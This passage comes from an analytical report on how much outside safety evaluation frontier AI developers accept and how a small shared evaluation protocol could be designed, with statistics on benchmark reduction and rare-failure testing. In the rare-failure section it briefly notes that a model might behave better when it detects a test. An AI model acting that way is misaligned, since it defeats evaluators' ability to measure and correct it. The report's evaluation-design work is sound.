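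However, a company that delays alone risks falling behind, so a developer might accept a longer delay if its competitors had to accept it too. A common delay would leave their order roughly the same. Amodei's figures are consistent with this. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable, but Parekh notes that Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long.

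That waiting period restricts research inside the company but not sales of the model, so it isn't direct evidence of how long developers would delay a launch. It is also a proposal from one developer, Anthropic, and nobody has yet held the company to it. Still, it suggests that developers care less about the length of a delay if everyone faces the same one.

### Disclosure to testers and disclosure to the public

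Developers now show outside evaluators far more than they did a year ago, but they still keep most of the details from the public.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR used both the full and the redacted drafts of Anthropic's report and asked for further evidence, which Anthropic supplied in writing and in conversation. Anthropic again shared an unredacted report for a review that METR (2026) published in March. Anthropic also tolerated criticism from METR (2026), which published a review in May finding that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

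In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators permanently. Six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices in October, with company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to leave out certain sensitive information.

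The first results, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), show how much that exception covers. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers can therefore see that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

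Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this arrangement is no real check because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. They also limit what we can infer about how much evaluation developers would accept. Anthropic gave very deep access to a group it had chosen and could remove, and it has not agreed to give the same access to any qualified tester who asks.

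The industry-wide pilot had similar limits. The four developers could not block METR's public report. METR considered this an improvement on earlier agreements, which had required it to submit some reports for approval. But the developers could remove or anonymise their own non-public information. METR had a relatively high bar for challenging these redactions because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor especially relevant.

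METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety, but such comparisons are the purpose of a shared protocol. CMIP can publish every model's results side by side, whereas METR gained access to four developers partly by avoiding this. Developers publish scores on well-known benchmarks when they launch a model, so they don't object to all comparisons. They may well object to comparisons they can't choose, especially if the results show whose model is the most dangerous.

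### Two readings of this behaviour

On one view, developers have plenty of spare capacity for evaluation because it costs little compared with training, and they resist it mostly because they have other priorities. If so, adding tests should have little effect on whether large developers take part, and small developers should object more. Firm pressure from governments or customers should overcome most objections.

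Some of the evidence fits this reading. Within a year, Anthropic went from sharing documents with METR to giving METR's staff desks, while developers released models faster than ever. Anthropic also found 100 people for alignment work when its management wanted to, and OpenAI changed the launch of GPT-5.6 when the government asked. But this reading does not explain why Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, refused the European code, or why OpenAI reportedly gave testers less time as its resources grew.

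The other reading is that time, specialist staff and confidentiality limit developers long before money does. If so, a developer would accept an expensive automated test in a quiet month but refuse a cheap one that delayed a launch by a week or revealed how it trained its model. Offering to pay for the tests would make little difference, and it would help much more to make them repeatable, schedule them away from launches and limit who sees the results.

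This explains more of what developers have done. They gave METR unusually deep access when no launch depended on it, Anthropic withheld evidence that could help competitors, and Google complained about slow approvals and trade secrets. The weakness of this explanation is that these limits can change. Anthropic's delay shows that developers have some choice over when they launch, and a company that says it lacks specialists could train more of them.

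The first reading is therefore probably right about money and the second about launch dates and confidentiality. Staff time could support either reading, because nobody publishes the hours involved. Developers could resolve much of this uncertainty by recording why they turn down requests from testers. If they mostly gave launch dates or confidentiality as the reason, a cheaper protocol would do little to increase participation.

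### Where the climate comparison fails

Modelling centres are mostly public bodies or universities, or depend on public money. They compete for funding and reputation but not for customers. A centre that publishes its results late may miss the IPCC's report, while an AI developer that launches late may lose customers to a competitor. Complaints about lateness in CMIP are therefore a poor guide to how much a week's delay harms a developer.

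Centres also gain directly from taking part, because they can compare their model with everyone else's and use the whole archive for their own research. One group found after CMIP5 that the project had brought it additional resources. An AI developer gets less in return. It might learn about a fault in its model, but the published results would also help competitors, regulators and people looking for weaknesses to exploit. It also risks more than the embarrassment a centre faces after a poor CMIP result, because a poor result in a safety test could keep its product off the market.

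Because there are so few AI developers, each can also bargain for exceptions in a way that few climate centres could. Forty-nine institutions registered for CMIP6, so the project could carry on if one dropped out. METR's pilot covered four companies, so losing one would have removed a quarter of the participants. But governments can compel a company to do things that CMIP can only ask of a centre.

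CMIP's experience is useful for understanding how the work of answering requests and coping with late changes accumulates, but it is a poor guide to how much of that work an AI company will accept.

### Likely limits for each kind of burden

The ranges below describe how much evaluation under a shared protocol a large frontier developer might accept, in addition to its own tests, if its main competitors took part on the same terms. They are the author's inferences, and no developer has agreed to them.

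| Burden | Probably acceptable | Likely to meet strong resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $5–25 million a year | Open-ended bills for tests that others keep adding |
| Staff | The equivalent of 5–25 full-time employees, spread over the year | Several testers needing the same specialists just before a launch |
| Calendar time | Three to four weeks of access alongside launch preparations, with up to two weeks of added delay for a flagship model and none for a minor update | Waiting for an answer with no deadline |
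| Disclosure | Deep access for a few vetted testers, with public conclusions and scores on agreed tests | Publishing training methods, computing details or most of the underlying evidence |

The ranges for money and staff come from the earlier examples of four and 22 releases a year. Anthropic's transfer of staff suggests that developers could meet the upper ends, but these are the least certain because no developer has faced a request of that size. The access period is close to what METR had with o3 and in its pilot, and to the 30 days in the US order. The two-week delay is based on OpenAI's 12-day restriction, which it accepted under pressure, and Anthropic's 14-day wait, which does not affect sales. Without a law or a similar commitment from competitors, the acceptable delay could easily be zero.

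## Getting the same comparison from fewer tests

Developers have limited time and staff, so a shared protocol has to be small. A designer can shrink one by dropping whole tests, much as CMIP7 dropped experiments, or by asking fewer questions in each test. Ranking models takes relatively few questions, but ruling out a rare dangerous behaviour takes far more than most benchmarks contain.

### How many questions a comparison needs

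Suppose a model passes a share p of n independent questions. The standard error of its score is:

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. For a model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, it is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. Another 100 questions could easily have given 66% or 74%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

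To tell a 70% model from a 75% model, a tester has to allow for the error in both scores. If each model gets its own questions, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The standard error of the difference is √((0.7 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ n) = √(0.3975 ÷ n).
2. By the usual 95% convention, a difference is clear if it is at least 1.96 standard errors.
3. A gap of 0.05 therefore needs n = 1.96² × 0.3975 ÷ 0.05² = 611 questions per model.

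Even with 611 questions, random variation will make the measured gap too small to be statistically significant about half the time. A tester needs about 1,250 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

The tester needs fewer questions if both models answer the same ones, because an unusually hard set then lowers both scores. Only the questions on which the models differ affect the comparison. Suppose the stronger model alone passes 10% of the questions, the weaker model alone passes 5%, and both pass or both fail the other 85%. The gap is still five points, but the 0.3975 in the formula falls to 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475. The tester needs 227 questions instead of 611, or about 460 instead of 1,250.

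This saving requires no extra runs, but testers have to share the result for every question, and most publish only a final score. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* recommends that benchmark operators publish one plain file with a row for each agent and task, which takes almost no extra work once the runs are finished.

### A subset that keeps the order

Many questions in a benchmark are redundant, because a model that answers one correctly nearly always answers certain others correctly too. A tester can group such questions, run one from each group and weight its result by the size of the group. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reported that 100 curated questions were enough to estimate a model's score accurately on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of about 14,000 questions.

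Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, later tested several methods on versions of six open models saved at successive stages of training. The tinyBenchmarks subsets ranked these versions better than 100 random questions did, but their scores fluctuated more from one stage to the next. A developer that tests a model several times during training could mistake a fluctuation for progress.

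For agents, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* proposes the simpler rule of keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. The study tested this on eight benchmarks with more than 70 model configurations, and always chose tasks without data from the agent being predicted. On one benchmark, only four of the 65 tasks fell in the range, so the rule did not work. On the other seven, it removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and kept the order of the agents close to that on the full benchmark, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.99 (1 means an identical order).

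The subset predicted scores less well than rankings. Its predictions explained 65% of the variation in full scores among agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, compared with 90% when the data included agents with the same scaffold. Both figures use whichever selection method worked best on each benchmark. A shortened test can therefore support the claim that one agent did better than another while giving a poor estimate of how good either is. This is a serious problem if a protocol sets a threshold, such as requiring extra safeguards for any model that passes half of the hacking tasks.

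Even the ranking may contain errors. In the hardest condition, the study's best methods ranked about one in ten pairs of agents in the wrong order. Six developers form 15 pairs, so at that rate one or two would be in the wrong order. These would most likely be pairs of models with similar scores, which are often the comparisons people care about most.

The rule also discards the hardest tasks, because a task that every agent fails can't separate one agent from another. In a test of dangerous abilities, however, the tester may be looking for the first model that passes such a task.

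### Item response theory

The 30–70% rule is a rough version of a method from educational testing. Item response theory gives each model an ability θ, and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models. The probability that the model answers correctly is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A question's information is how much one answer reveals about the model's ability. It equals a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the model's chance of answering correctly and a is how sharply that chance rises with ability. The table gives this value for three invented questions and two models.

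| Question | b | a | P if θ = 1 | Information if θ = 1 | P if θ = 3 | Information if θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 1 | 88% | 0.10 | 98% | 0.02 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 98% | 0.07 |
| Hard | 3 | 1 | 12% | 0.10 | 50% | 0.25 |

For the weaker model, one medium question is nearly as useful as ten easy ones. For the stronger model, the hard question is the most useful, although it discriminates less sharply.

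The tester scores a model by finding the ability that would make its actual answers most probable. A model that passes the easy and medium questions but fails the hard one gets an ability of about 2.0, while a model that passes the easy and hard questions but fails the medium one gets 1.0. Both passed two of the three questions, but the medium question counts for more because it is a better guide to ability, and the success on the hard one may have been luck.

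Hofmann and colleagues estimated the difficulties and discriminations from the published results of 102 models, so the savings on each new model depend on many earlier models having been run on the full test.

### Choosing the next question from earlier answers

If the most informative question depends on the model's ability, a fixed subset can't be best for every model. Adaptive testing chooses questions during the test:

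1. Start with one question and record the answer.
2. Estimate the model's ability from all the answers so far.
3. Pick the unused question with the most information at that ability.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

A right answer usually leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one. Hofmann and colleagues compared this method with choosing questions at random on six benchmarks, using 61 to 94 saved versions of each model. They ranked the versions on one benchmark and checked how much the ranks differed from those on another benchmark that tests the same ability. The table gives the average difference, so lower is better.

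| Questions | Random, scored by percentage correct | Random, scored by item response theory | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Fifty adaptively chosen questions did slightly better than 500 random ones. With 500 questions, the method of choosing them hardly affected the ranking, but adaptive scores were still much steadier between stages of training. Mislabelled questions also appeared about 75 times less often in the adaptive tests, because a question with a wrong answer key does a poor job of separating stronger models from weaker ones.

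Studies from 2026 report even larger cuts. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reliably estimated a new model's ability from only 50 of 37,682 questions. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the method to six safety benchmarks, aiming for a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full benchmark. Where the method could reach that target, adaptive testing reduced the amount of testing by at least 80%.

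*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of the field, describes practical drawbacks of adaptive tests. The tester must wait for each answer, or batch of answers, before choosing what comes next. That hardly matters for short questions, but 50 agent tasks of 44 minutes each would take 37 hours if run one after another and less than an hour if run in parallel. Models also take different tests, which makes results harder to reproduce and compare directly. A developer whose model did badly could reasonably ask why it got different questions from a competitor's model.

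Spagliardi and colleagues also tried a fixed subset of informative questions, which saved between 80% and 99.8%. This seems the better choice for a shared protocol because every model answers the same questions, the tester can run them all at once, and the comparison keeps the benefit of pairing.

### Stopping once the result is clear

Some savings involve no statistical loss. Suppose a protocol has 100 questions and a threshold of 50 correct answers. Once a model has 50 right or 51 wrong, the remaining questions can't change the outcome. A model that answers 90% correctly would reach 50 after about 56 questions.

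A tester can also stop asking questions once the estimate is precise enough. Hofmann and colleagues stopped when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. One model needed around 20 questions early in its training and more than 80 midway through, so a fixed number would have been too large early on or too small later.

Stopping as soon as one model seems to be ahead is riskier. If two models are equally good, a tester who checks for a difference five times during a test, at the usual 95% confidence level each time, will wrongly find one about 14% of the time. Each check therefore needs a stricter threshold than 95%, and the organisers have to set it before the test starts. Otherwise a tester can keep going until the model they prefer is ahead.

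### Giving each participant part of the suite

Large school surveys such as PISA divide their questions into blocks and give each pupil only some of the blocks. Together the pupils answer the whole set, so the survey can describe a country's pupils without giving anyone a long exam.

A shared AI protocol could do the same. The organisers could split 300 questions into six blocks of 50, labelled A to F, and give each of six developers two neighbouring blocks. The first developer would run A and B, the second B and C, and the sixth F and A. Each developer would run 100 questions instead of 300, and two developers would run each block. The first and third developers would have no questions in common, so the organisers would have to compare their models indirectly, using item response theory to correct for differences in difficulty between the blocks.

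The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, relies on a similar correction. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks, so not every model has to take every test. The scores are still uncertain enough that two models a few points apart could easily be ranked in the wrong order. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

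Rotating blocks suit school surveys, which report on thousands of pupils as a group, better than AI protocols, which have to report on each model. If each developer ran 100 questions instead of 300, it would do a third of the work, but the standard error at a 70% pass rate would rise from 2.6 points to 4.6. Most comparisons would also be between models that had no questions in common, so shared questions couldn't make them more precise. A model might also have a dangerous ability that only a block it wasn't given would have revealed. Rotating blocks are therefore more useful for describing the industry as a whole than for making decisions about one model.

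### Stronger models and longer tasks

All these methods rely on results from existing models, but a frontier protocol has to test models that are better than any before them. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no earlier model could answer all get the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test soon gives a stronger model these questions, but can't tell which of them are harder. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the difficulty estimates regularly with new results.

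This evidence for using fewer tests comes from models much weaker than today's best. The tests compared versions ranging from nearly untrained to fully trained, on benchmarks that are now too easy for frontier models. Models that differ this much are easier to rank than a few frontier models with similar scores. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and GPT-4.1 had reached 90.2% in 2025. When a full benchmark no longer separates models, no selection of its questions can recover the differences.

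The study of agent benchmarks did test its rule on newer agents. It chose tasks using the agents submitted up to a given date, then predicted the rank of the next one, and the rank correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher. But the only benchmark with detailed dates covered three and a half months. According to the study, the selection of tasks gets worse over time, and a large jump in ability can quickly make it useless. It recommends occasional runs of the full benchmark as a check. A reliable first selection also needs full results from five to ten agents, and lasting stability needs about 15, but a newly written private test has no earlier results to use.

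Benchmarks of long agent tasks have even less room for cuts. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) expanded a benchmark of long computer tasks from 46 tasks to 77 across 13 domains, or about six per domain. Under the assumptions of the paired example above, two models would have to score nearly nine points apart on 77 tasks for the difference to be clear. Halving the suite would leave about three tasks per domain. Running each task several times would reduce the effect of luck in any single attempt, but the result would still depend on which 77 tasks the designers wrote.

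Testers could also use fewer tasks by getting more information from each one. The same benchmark scores an agent's progress through the parts of a task instead of recording only success or failure, so an agent that completes nine steps out of ten scores higher than one that fails at the first. The steps aren't independent, because an early mistake can ruin the rest, so ten steps provide less information than ten separate tasks would.

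Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Good tasks are scarce for tests at this level, so a method for removing tasks is of little help.

### Reducing the suite to one number

The most extreme reduction would replace the whole suite of tests with a single measurement. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the next three words of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(probability), here 1.39, and its perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely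 words.

Researchers can measure perplexity without agents, graders or test environments, and they already track it during pretraining. It also keeps falling after models have reached the top of ordinary benchmarks. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI measured on a fixed set of its own unpublished code. Since early 2026, the loss has been falling about seven times as fast as from 2022 to 2025.

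Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then proposed using the measure to set shared limits on how capable AI may become. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objected that the loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, includes these figures for OpenAI's models, with the score of each on an index of capability:

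| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable of the two.

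Kaplan also objects that developers under a limit could shift a model's measured perplexity by changing how they train it or format the test, and that they would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of such manipulation in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never predicts the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from honest design choices. A perplexity limit would give developers a reason to make a model look worse than it is, the reverse of the usual incentive with benchmarks.

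Larsen and colleagues still support the idea as one part of a wider set of limits. They think a third party could fairly easily create a common text for all developers. This would let outsiders compare levels, whereas now they can compare only trends because each company uses its own code. Pachocki had acknowledged this problem and the neglect of later training, and had proposed combining perplexity with other measurements.

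Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best models' overall trend (95% interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov does not assume, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

Adding perplexity to a protocol therefore takes little effort. It would be a poor replacement for the other tests, though, because it can show that pretraining has sped up but not whether the finished model can break into a computer or will deceive its user. Developers may also hesitate to publish it, as Pachocki did with figures that show competitors where OpenAI stands.

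### Why rare failures need so many runs

Shorter tests work for rankings because ordinary successes and failures are common enough to reveal a pattern. A dangerous behaviour may occur once in thousands of runs. If its true rate is q, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability drops to 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3 ÷ n

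| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be about | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Cutting a safety test from 3,000 runs to 50 might preserve the ranking of the models, but if no failures appear, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 6%. And if a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of catching it.

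The methods in this section can make it harder to show that a particular failure is rare. A question that no model has ever failed gives almost no information about which model is better, so an adaptive test would skip it and the 30–70% rule would delete it. Sharing the runs among developers doesn't help either, because 5,000 clean runs on each of six models support an upper bound of 0.01% on the average failure rate of the six, but only 0.06% on the rate of any one of them. The strong results of Spagliardi and colleagues are for ranking models on safety benchmarks, not for showing that a particular failure is rare.

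Thirty thousand runs would cost about $55,000 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per attempt, which a large developer could afford. Making the runs varied enough is harder. The bound applies only if they are a fair sample of the situations in which people will use the model, and 30,000 runs of the same 77 tasks would not be a fair sample. The bound would also be meaningless if the model behaves better when it detects a test.

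Red-teamers can find a rare failure in far fewer runs by searching for the situations most likely to cause it. One confirmed failure proves that the behaviour exists. But if they find none, they can't use the 3/n rule to estimate how often the model would fail in ordinary use, because they didn't choose the situations at random.

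## A worked design for a small shared AI evaluation protocol

This protocol is invented for illustration, and most of its numbers are assumptions that a real organiser would have to replace. Six developers take part, and the budget is for one developer that makes four major releases and eight minor updates a year. A sponsor is any organisation that proposes a test, such as a government institute or a university group.

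### A ceiling before any proposals

Unlike in CMIP6, the organisers publish three limits for each developer before they invite proposals:

- **Money:** $2 million a year for computing, outside experts and a share of the organisers' costs.
- **Staff:** 80 staff-weeks a year, or about 1.7 full-time employees.
- **Time:** 21 calendar days of access to each major release, alongside launch preparations and with no added delay.

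The limits on money and staff are less than half of the minimum that large developers would probably accept, because that minimum is a guess, smaller developers have to be able to take part, and dangerous models will need extra testing. The 21 days of testing fit within a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that developers would share models with a standards body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. That would leave up to nine days to decide what to do about the results.

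The organisers could instead read the proposals first and then decide how much testing is worthwhile. They would know more about the benefits, but by then every test would have a sponsor defending it.

### Who runs the tests

AI leaders disagree about who should test frontier models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release, Hassabis wants an industry-funded body under federal oversight, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wants an international forum led by the United States.

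Their companies have since started planning a body without government oversight, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for testing models before release and certify outside auditors. 李 adds in a Chinese summary of the same plans, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, that the working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The US Commerce Department's testing centre already runs some tests, so the two could overlap.

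Developers can run tests quickly on their own machines without giving outsiders access to an unreleased model. But they benefit from good scores, and they would have to see the questions and could then train on them. A central body can keep the questions private and test every model in the same way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a third option, in which private auditors with deep and secure access to a company's non-public information check its safety claims as well as its models.

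In this example, a central team of ten runs the core tests over a secure connection. With 24 major releases a year from six developers, the team can spend 20 staff-weeks on each release. The budget is another reason for this choice, because staff time is the tightest limit. If each core test took a developer two more staff-weeks to run, that developer's yearly total would rise by 40 staff-weeks.

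### Which releases to test

Testing every release in full is the safest rule, but it would take this developer at least 180 staff-weeks a year, more than twice the ceiling. Testing only "major" releases takes less staff time but gives developers an incentive to call a major release an update.

The protocol therefore uses a short screen to decide which models go through the full core. Developers already make similar comparisons. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes comparing a new model with one already tested to judge its relative risk. In this protocol's screen, both models answer the same 460 questions, which gives about an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain. At $2 a question, this costs about $1,000. A model that gains five points or more goes through the full core, whatever its developer calls it, as does any model from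 a new pretraining run.

Developers always compare an update with the last model that went through the full core. If they compared each update with the one before, five updates could each gain two points without triggering a full retest, and the final model would score ten points higher than the last fully tested one.

### Five tests and the decisions they inform

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published common guidance for outside testers in July 2026. *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that testers start by establishing why they are running an evaluation. The protocol is stricter and requires a sponsor to name a decision, the person who will make it, and the result that would change it.

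A test can measure something real without providing the information needed for a decision. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that uses automatic checks to grade an AI model's code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of the software projects to review models' solutions, and found that they would not have merged many of the solutions that had passed the checks. A company could not have relied on the score alone to decide whether to let a model change its software without review.

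| Core test | Decision | Size | Cost per release | Developer's staff-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Who may use the model's hacking abilities | 80 tasks × 5 attempts × $50 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Biology and chemistry | Whether to block more questions about dangerous substances | 500 questions × 2 attempts × $2 | $2,000 | 1 |
| AI research | Whether to tighten security before employees use the model to build its successor | 40 tasks × 5 attempts × $200 | $40,000 | 2 |
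| Acting without permission | Whether customers may let the model work without human approval | 3,000 situations × $10 | $30,000 | 1 |
| Safeguards | Whether the protections against misuse are ready for launch | 200 hours of red-teaming × $150 | $30,000 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **$122,000** | **8** |

The protocol leaves out general tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge because developers and outside testers already publish many of them. It is also hard to name a safety decision that depends on one, although such tests may be better measures of progress.

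Only the biology and chemistry test is clearly covered by the network's guidance, which excludes agent tests, red-teaming and tests of how a model tends to behave. The guidance also leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, so there is no official standard yet for how small a core can be.

### Optional tests

As in CMIP7, the tests outside the core fall into two optional layers. Developers can use the staff time left under the ceiling for up to three priority tests. The organisers publish an order for these tests so that developers with little time all start with the same one. All other tests are open tests, which sponsors run on the public model after launch at their own expense.

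Open tests take almost none of the developer's time, but they come too late to prevent a bad launch. That delay is acceptable when testing for political bias, for example, because the developer can fix the model later, but it makes open tests a poor choice for testing whether the model can help someone make a pathogen.

Optional tests are worth keeping, even though dropping them would remove any pressure to run them, because new tests need to be tried out before they enter the core. After a test has run as a priority test for a year, its sponsor can show how much effort it takes to run and whether anyone used the results.

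### A limit on reporting

For each core test, the central team publishes the score, its margin of error, the test version and the main settings, including how long the model could reason and whether its safeguards were on. It also produces one file with a row for each attempt at each task, which only the developer and vetted testers can see. Sponsors can't add fields during the year.

Publishing everything would let outsiders check the results and look for patterns nobody had planned to study. But full records could reveal private questions, dangerous methods or details of the model. The team therefore stores the complete logs, as the network's guidance recommends, but doesn't require anyone to prepare them for publication.

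For the biology test, the organisers can borrow the list of reporting items from an existing standard called STREAM instead of writing their own. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM to check reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If developers' reports are already checked against STREAM, a second format would only add work.

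### Trial first, then freeze

The central team tries out next year's tests between October and December, using models already on sale, to avoid the late changes that troubled CMIP. It first runs a few tasks from each test, as the network recommends, and then runs the full set once. Two developers, one large and one small, check that the instructions make sense. On 1 January the team freezes the questions, software, scoring rules and settings for a year.

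The freeze has to cover the software as well as the questions, because software changes can alter scores. Epoch AI is a research group that runs its own version of SWE-bench Verified. Its *SWE-bench Verified* records a major upgrade in February 2026 to the scaffold, the test environments and the token limits. When the group retested its key models on the new version, their scores rose significantly. Three smaller updates followed within a month, none of which it expected to change existing scores. Upgrading was reasonable for a public benchmark, and a protocol that never improved its software would underestimate new models. But if six developers had to supply access for a repeat after every upgrade, it would be a lot of work. A yearly freeze would limit the repeats, though it could leave a known flaw in place for up to 12 months.

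The central team also needs practice questions to find the prompts that bring out a model's full ability. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of a test's questions for this and keeping the rest for the final score. With 80 hacking tasks, that would leave about 20 for the final score, and the standard error at a 70% pass rate would double from about five points to ten. Under the protocol, the team avoids this by practising on tasks from retired tests.

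### Errors found after the freeze

When an error is found late, AI testers who kept the logs can often correct the result without running the model again, which gives them an advantage over climate modelling centres.

| Error | Response | Extra work for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer or faulty grader | Grade the saved answers again | None |
| A few impossible tasks, or tasks whose answers have leaked | Remove them for every model and recalculate | None |
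| Fault that changed how the model behaved during the test | Repeat the affected tasks, but only if the result could change a decision | Comes out of a reserve |
| Faults in more than a tenth of the tasks | Suspend the test until the next yearly version | None |

The reserve for each release is $28,000, three staff-weeks and two days. That is enough money to repeat the hacking test once but not the AI research test. Repeating every affected test would give cleaner data, but most repeats would change a score slightly without changing the decision.

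SWE-bench Verified shows how long a serious fault can go unnoticed. Three experts reviewed each of its problems before its launch in August 2024. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). For instance, some automatic checks required a specific function name that the problem never mentioned, and others tested for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

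That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole test. If no model could legitimately solve them, the highest legitimate score was about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. Under the one-tenth rule, organisers would have kept the test if they relied on that estimate and suspended it if they relied on OpenAI's audit.

### Counting results that already exist

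Developers also test models for governments, auditors and their own system cards (the reports they publish with a new model). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum internal standards by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. If each auditor designs its own tests, some of those tests will probably repeat parts of the core.

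The protocol accepts an existing result if the tester ran the frozen version of the test on the same model. The central team repeats a random tenth of the tasks as a check. If a regulator had already obtained the hacking and biology results for every major release, the developer would save up to 12 staff-weeks and $88,000 a year.

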